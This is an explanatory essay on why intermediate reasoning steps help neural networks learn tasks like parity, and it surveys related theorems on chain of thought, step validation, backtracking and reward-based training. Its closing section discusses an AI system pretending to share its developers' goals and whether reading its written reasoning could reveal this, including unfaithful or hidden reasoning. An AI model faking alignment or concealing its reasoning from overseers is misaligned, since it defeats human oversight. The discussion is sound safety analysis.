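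Gradient training can also avoid the negative result. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn, including parity, if the network starts from specially constructed weights. These weights make the network carry out another learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, during training, and don't contain the answer themselves. The method requires processing examples one at a time and fails when each update averages over a large batch. Shoshani and Shamir call such constructions "sufficiently contrived", and nobody trains language models this way. Still, Wies and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their negative result doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent.

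The parity result shows a gap between training with and without intermediate steps only for a class of gradient methods. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that no efficient algorithm can learn certain other tasks without such steps, but this claim depends on unproved assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory.

### The experiment with transformers

Wies and colleagues also trained 12-layer transformers on the same task, with and without the supervised intermediate steps. They used batches of 32 examples and repeated each setting with three random seeds. They counted a model as having begun to learn once its accuracy on held-out inputs passed 60%. The exact threshold hardly matters, because accuracy rose above 95% very soon afterwards.

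| Input bits | Possible subsets | Updates before learning began, with steps | Updates before learning began, without steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 79 | 185 |
| 16 | 12,870 | 333 | about 212,000 |
| 18 | 48,620 | not reported | about 1.5 million |
| 32 | about 600 million | 1,480 | none after more than 2 million |
| 128 | 2.4 × 10³⁷ | about 58,000 | none after 100,000 |
| 256 | 5.8 × 10⁷⁵ | about 720,000 | none after 100,000 |

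Without the intermediate steps, every two additional bits between 8 and 18 multiplied the number of updates needed to learn parity by between four and eight. If a factor of seven continued to hold, 32 bits would take about a trillion updates. The failure at 32 bits is therefore expected under exponential growth, but a run of two million updates could not have shown that learning never happens. The figure for 18 bits is rough because results varied widely across the three seeds.

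The difference is clearest in the 16-bit models. Without intermediate steps, a model processed about 6.8 million examples before it began to learn, around a hundred times the 65,536 possible inputs. With them, it needed about 10,700 examples, fewer than a sixth of the possible inputs.

With supervised intermediate steps, doubling the input length d usually multiplied the number of training updates needed by four to eight, though the final doubling, from 128 to 256 bits, multiplied it by twelve. Over the whole range, the number of updates grew roughly as the cube of d, far below the theorem's exponent of 48. After 100,000 updates, the 128-bit models had reached 99.96% accuracy, while the 256-bit models were still at chance.

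The models trained with intermediate steps had both better training data and more room to compute before answering. The experiment doesn't separate these advantages, because it included no models that could write extra symbols without being trained on correct ones. The negative theorem suggests that more room alone would not have been enough, because it applies to any network whose gradients stay polynomial in size and which is trained only on final answers.

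The positive theorem covers only the Elman network. For transformers, the 2022 paper offers evidence but no proof. Kim and Suzuki later proved that a simplified single-layer transformer learns parity in one update under teacher forcing. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning through Internalization* (2026) both prove that simplified transformers can learn from the intermediate steps and then stop writing them out.

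## From parity to chain-of-thought reasoning

Gaussian elimination learns parity from final answers alone, so parity can't establish that intermediate steps are ever necessary. The 2022 paper's most general theorem covers every function computable in polynomial time. Some of these functions appear impossible to learn efficiently from final answers alone, by Gaussian elimination or any other method.

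### Every efficient computation as a list of steps

For inputs of a given length, any such function has a circuit of polynomial size. A circuit is a network of logic gates such as AND and OR, and here each gate has a small, fixed number of inputs. Wies and colleagues put the gates in an order in which each one comes after those that feed it, then write the gate values after the input as steps. For example, this is the sequence for a circuit that finds the majority of three bits:

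| Position | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meaning | The input | Bit 1 AND bit 2 | Bit 1 OR bit 2 | Bit 3 AND symbol 5 | Answer: symbol 4 OR symbol 6 |

Each step reads two earlier symbols, as in the parity tree, so most of the parity proof carries over. But the gates can now follow different rules, so the proof gives each gate's two inputs different weights. With weights of 2 and 1, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 add up to 0, 1, 2 and 3. A cubic polynomial can take any desired values at four points, so every two-input gate is simple enough for the network to learn.

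The bound on the number of updates is again polynomial but very large. By the formula in the appendix, it grows roughly like T⁵⁰, where T now counts the gates as well as the input bits. For a circuit with about d² gates, the bound grows roughly like d¹⁰⁰.

The theorem's negative half relies on cryptography. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct functions that are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. A learner that predicted new outputs better than chance would reveal that the function was not random. So if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no polynomial-time learner can do noticeably better than guessing. Wies and colleagues also give an alternative argument, based on work by Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, that assumes no efficient algorithm can certify that certain random logic formulas have no solution.

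In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted a different hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The 2022 theorem assumes only that no polynomial-time learner exists. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial, so the refutation does not by itself undermine the theorem.

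### Who supplies the steps?

One objection is that labelling every gate reveals too much. A cipher is secure only while its internal values are hidden, and the training data here contain all of them. The learner still has to find which earlier symbols each step reads and what rule it applies, but that is a small search. With 100 earlier symbols, there are 4,950 pairs and 16 possible two-input gates, or 79,200 candidate rules, and a program could test each one against the data. By the standard PAC bound, about 1,400 examples would be enough to get the step right 99% of the time, with 95% confidence. The learnability of such tasks is therefore unsurprising once the data include every gate. The theorem's contribution is to show that ordinary gradient training of a general-purpose network also succeeds.

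Shashua has since sharpened the objection. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, discuss a 2023 theorem by Eran Malach, which shows that a next-token predictor can learn any efficient deterministic algorithm from records of its steps. They object that anyone who can produce such records usually has the algorithm already, "so why bother learning it". The same objection applies to the 2022 theorem, since gate values are such a record. It is weaker when people can do a step but can't program it, as when they mark the vehicles in a camera image. But marking vehicles depends on thousands of pixels rather than a few earlier bits, so the 2022 theorem doesn't cover it.

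Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number of steps would help as much. For parity, a simple count suggests that it would not, at least if the steps are themselves parities. Together, the steps must include all d/2 relevant bits, so if there are only a few steps, at least one must combine a large share of those bits. With 128 input bits, adding a single step that computes the parity of half the relevant bits still leaves about 10³⁰ candidate subsets for that step, compared with 2.4 × 10³⁷ for the whole task.

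### Computing, training and prompting

The 2022 theorem supports the claim that intermediate steps in the training data make a task easier to learn. This is easy to confuse with two other claims about chain of thought, that writing steps lets a model compute more and that steps in a prompt help a model that has finished training.

The claim about computing comes from the design of transformers, which pass each symbol through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations a model can perform in sequence before answering. Writing a step and reading it back gives the model another pass through the layers. Kim and Suzuki cite a 2023 result by Feng and colleagues that transformers of constant size can solve basic arithmetic tasks by writing out steps but not by answering directly. The parity experiment shows a different obstacle, the difficulty of finding the right weights. The 16-bit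 models without steps eventually learned the task, so the network was able to compute the answer.

Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) address the claim about prompts in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*. Their prompt contains examples solved in k steps, and the model's weights stay fixed. They describe a method that uses the examples to fit one predictor from the input to the first step, another from the first step to the second, and so on, then chains them together. They construct a transformer that carries out this method while reading the prompt, with each layer performing one gradient descent update. The number of examples it needs depends on the hardest single step rather than the complexity of the whole task.

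For sparse parity, in which only a few of the input bits matter, Yang and colleagues prove that the same method fails without intermediate steps, however many examples the prompt contains, because a single predictor of the kind they use can't represent the answer. The method succeeds when given suitable steps. In experiments with real language models, accuracy rose as the hardest step became easier. On two difficult logic tasks, adding steps sometimes raised accuracy from nearly random to nearly perfect.

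The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that pretraining finds them. It does cover a case missing from the 2023 theory of task recognition, in which the transformer builds a new rule from the prompt instead of choosing among tasks from its pretraining.

### Learning parity in one update

Kim and Suzuki's result for a one-layer transformer has far smaller requirements than the 2022 guarantee. It needs only one update and somewhat more than d² examples.

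Their proof writes bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity of two bits is their product. For each step, the gradient in effect multiplies the correct value by two earlier symbols and adds up the results over all the examples. With 10,000 examples, the right pair gives a total of 10,000 because every product is 1, while a wrong pair gives a total of around 100 because the products mostly cancel. One large update is enough to direct the model's attention to the right pairs. The setting is heavily simplified because attention depends only on position and the rule for combining two bits is built in, so the model only has to learn which positions to attend to.

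Kim and Suzuki also consider training without teacher forcing. Errors then build up along the chain, so they add a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones are informative. The model learns the tree one level at a time and needs log₂ k updates for k relevant bits, or five updates for 32 bits. In an experiment with 64-bit inputs, a version without the filter improved on individual steps but never on the final answer. Training still compares each step with its correct value, so someone has to supply those values.

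### Checking steps instead of supplying them

Most problems don't come with a list of correct steps. In *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues, including Wies and Levine, consider a model that has to find the steps itself. The paper starts from the way errors accumulate. If each of k steps fails with probability ε, the whole chain succeeds with probability about e^(−kε). With a 1% failure rate per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time.

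Their remedy is to test each step before building on it. The system assembles a program from smaller functions. At each step, the model proposes several candidate functions, each with a validator that can recognise a correct output. The system runs the candidates on m random inputs and discards any that make a mistake. With |P| candidates per step and at most k_max steps, the finished program has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

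m ≥ (2k_max / ε) × log(|P| k_max / δ).

For 100 candidates, 20 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 42,000 test inputs. The proof uses the union bound again, this time to divide the permitted error equally among the steps.

These tests check only that each function works correctly by itself. The system also needs a "decomposition oracle", which confirms that the functions together solve the original problem. The work therefore shifts from writing correct steps to checking proposed ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that validators and oracles are hard to build in poorly understood fields. Their method also needs many inputs of the same kind, so it suits writing a sorting program better than answering a single historical question.

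### The Diligent Learner

The 2025 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua returns to learning from written solutions. Textbook solutions usually leave out the false starts. According to the paper, existing training methods therefore face at least one of three obstacles: the model drifts into situations it never saw in training, it doesn't learn to search, or the search takes exponential time.

Their example of drift is a parity problem. The input has 2n bits, and the first step is to compute the parity of a hidden subset of n of them. Each later step combines the previous result with one more bit. A model trained on correct solutions learns the later steps quickly but does no better than chance on the first, for the reasons given in the 2022 paper. Teacher forcing hides this during training by replacing every wrong output with the right value. At test time, a wrong first value makes every later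 step wrong, so the final answer is wrong about half the time.

This is consistent with the 2022 lemma on teacher forcing. The lemma bounds the final error by the sum of the step errors, and here the first step alone has an error rate of 50%. The 2022 theorem excludes such cases because it applies only when every step depends on just a few earlier symbols.

Real solutions often break that requirement, because a mathematician may have several reasonable next moves and no way to know in advance which will work. If a model picks a correct next step only 20% of the time, the errors add up to more than 100% after two steps, so the lemma provides no guarantee.

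Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a "Diligent Learner", which follows one line of reasoning at a time and goes back when it fails. They assume a reliable validator and two learnable skills:

- After any correct partial solution, the model can learn to produce a correct next step with at least some fixed probability γ.
- After a long enough failed attempt, the model can learn to return to the last correct step.

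Training works backwards through known solutions, starting with the last step. The model's successes serve as examples of good steps, and its failures as examples of when to go back. Training then covers the last two steps, and so on. At each stage the model has already learned to handle the rest of the path, which keeps the search from growing exponentially.

Suppose every solution has fewer than T steps, counting the problem statement as the first, and the model tries at most B = log(T/δ)/γ continuations at each point, rounded up. If both skills are accurate enough, it finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4δ and goes back at most (B − 1)(T − 1) times. For γ = 20%, T = 20 and a 95% chance of success, the limits are 37 tries at each point and 684 returns in total. Without going back, a model would get 18 steps in a row right about once in four trillion attempts.

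The assumption about going back is demanding, although the paper calls it and the others mild. In this example, the formula allows the model to return to the wrong place after at most one in every 16,000 failed attempts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that the model can often go back too short a distance without much harm, as long as it rarely goes back too far.

One of their examples also fits poorly with the assumption about next steps. It runs n parity problems side by side, so the first step has to guess n bits at once and succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows instead of staying fixed. Treating each bit as a separate step would resolve this. They leave tests on real reasoning data to future work.

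### Rewards for the final answer

Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, without showing them any steps. The hardness half of the 2022 theorem applies to this method too. On a yes-or-no question, the reward depends only on whether the model's answer was right, so it gives the model no more information than the correct answer would. If no efficient algorithm can learn a function from its correct answers, none can learn it from these rewards alone. Rewards can help only if the model has already learned something useful in pretraining.

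*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) studies a model that searches a maze after learning every legal move in pretraining. The maze has W branches, one of which ends at the goal, and each branch has K stretches with L parallel passages. Further training on the shortest correct paths teaches the model to go forward reliably but not to leave a dead end, because none of the examples contains one. A model that is instead rewarded for reaching the goal and penalized for long routes also learns to go straight back from dead ends.

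The rewarded model's search time grows like W × K, compared with W × Lᴷ for the model trained on correct paths. In an experiment with 15 branches, 15 stretches and five passages, the rewarded model needed about 900 moves. For the model trained on correct paths, the formula gives about 460 billion moves, ignoring constant factors.

Training on correct paths makes the search worse here. The pretrained model chooses moves at random and, by a standard formula for random walks, needs at most about 52,000 of them on average to reach the goal. It therefore succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative. By contrast, in the hardest examples from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, the chance of success is around 2⁻ⁿ, so a model would almost never receive a reward.

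Much of the gap exists because the maze model has access only to its last move. When Wei and Kim prevent it from repeating a move, the gap shrinks to a factor of L, which is five in this example. Ordinary training on examples also works if the examples are searches produced by the model trained with rewards, including the dead ends. This supports Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's view that correct solutions alone are poor training data for learning to search. In this maze, however, backtracking does emerge from rewards alone, which they had doubted.

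### The alignment reading

Some alignment researchers have taken the 2022 result as evidence about what early powerful AI systems will look like. *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research* (sevdeawesome, 2024) quotes a commenter named Bogdan, who cites the result alongside Malach's theorem. Bogdan argues that if written steps help models learn, and not only compute, the first AI systems able to transform society will probably have trained on such steps. The post applies this to AI systems that do alignment research. If they have to reason in text, people can read the reasoning and may catch a system that is only pretending to share its developers' goals.

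The theorem gives this argument limited support. Steps that help during training need not appear in a finished model's output, as the two 2026 papers on internalization proved for simplified transformers. Bogdan allowed that developers might later replace the written steps with something less transparent.

The theorem also assumes that each step is correct and that later steps depend on it. In a real model, the written reasoning may not be the true reason for the answer. sevdeawesome discusses this as a problem of faithfulness. The steps in the theorem are also the values of logic gates, so a person could read every 0 and 1 without understanding what the computation was for.
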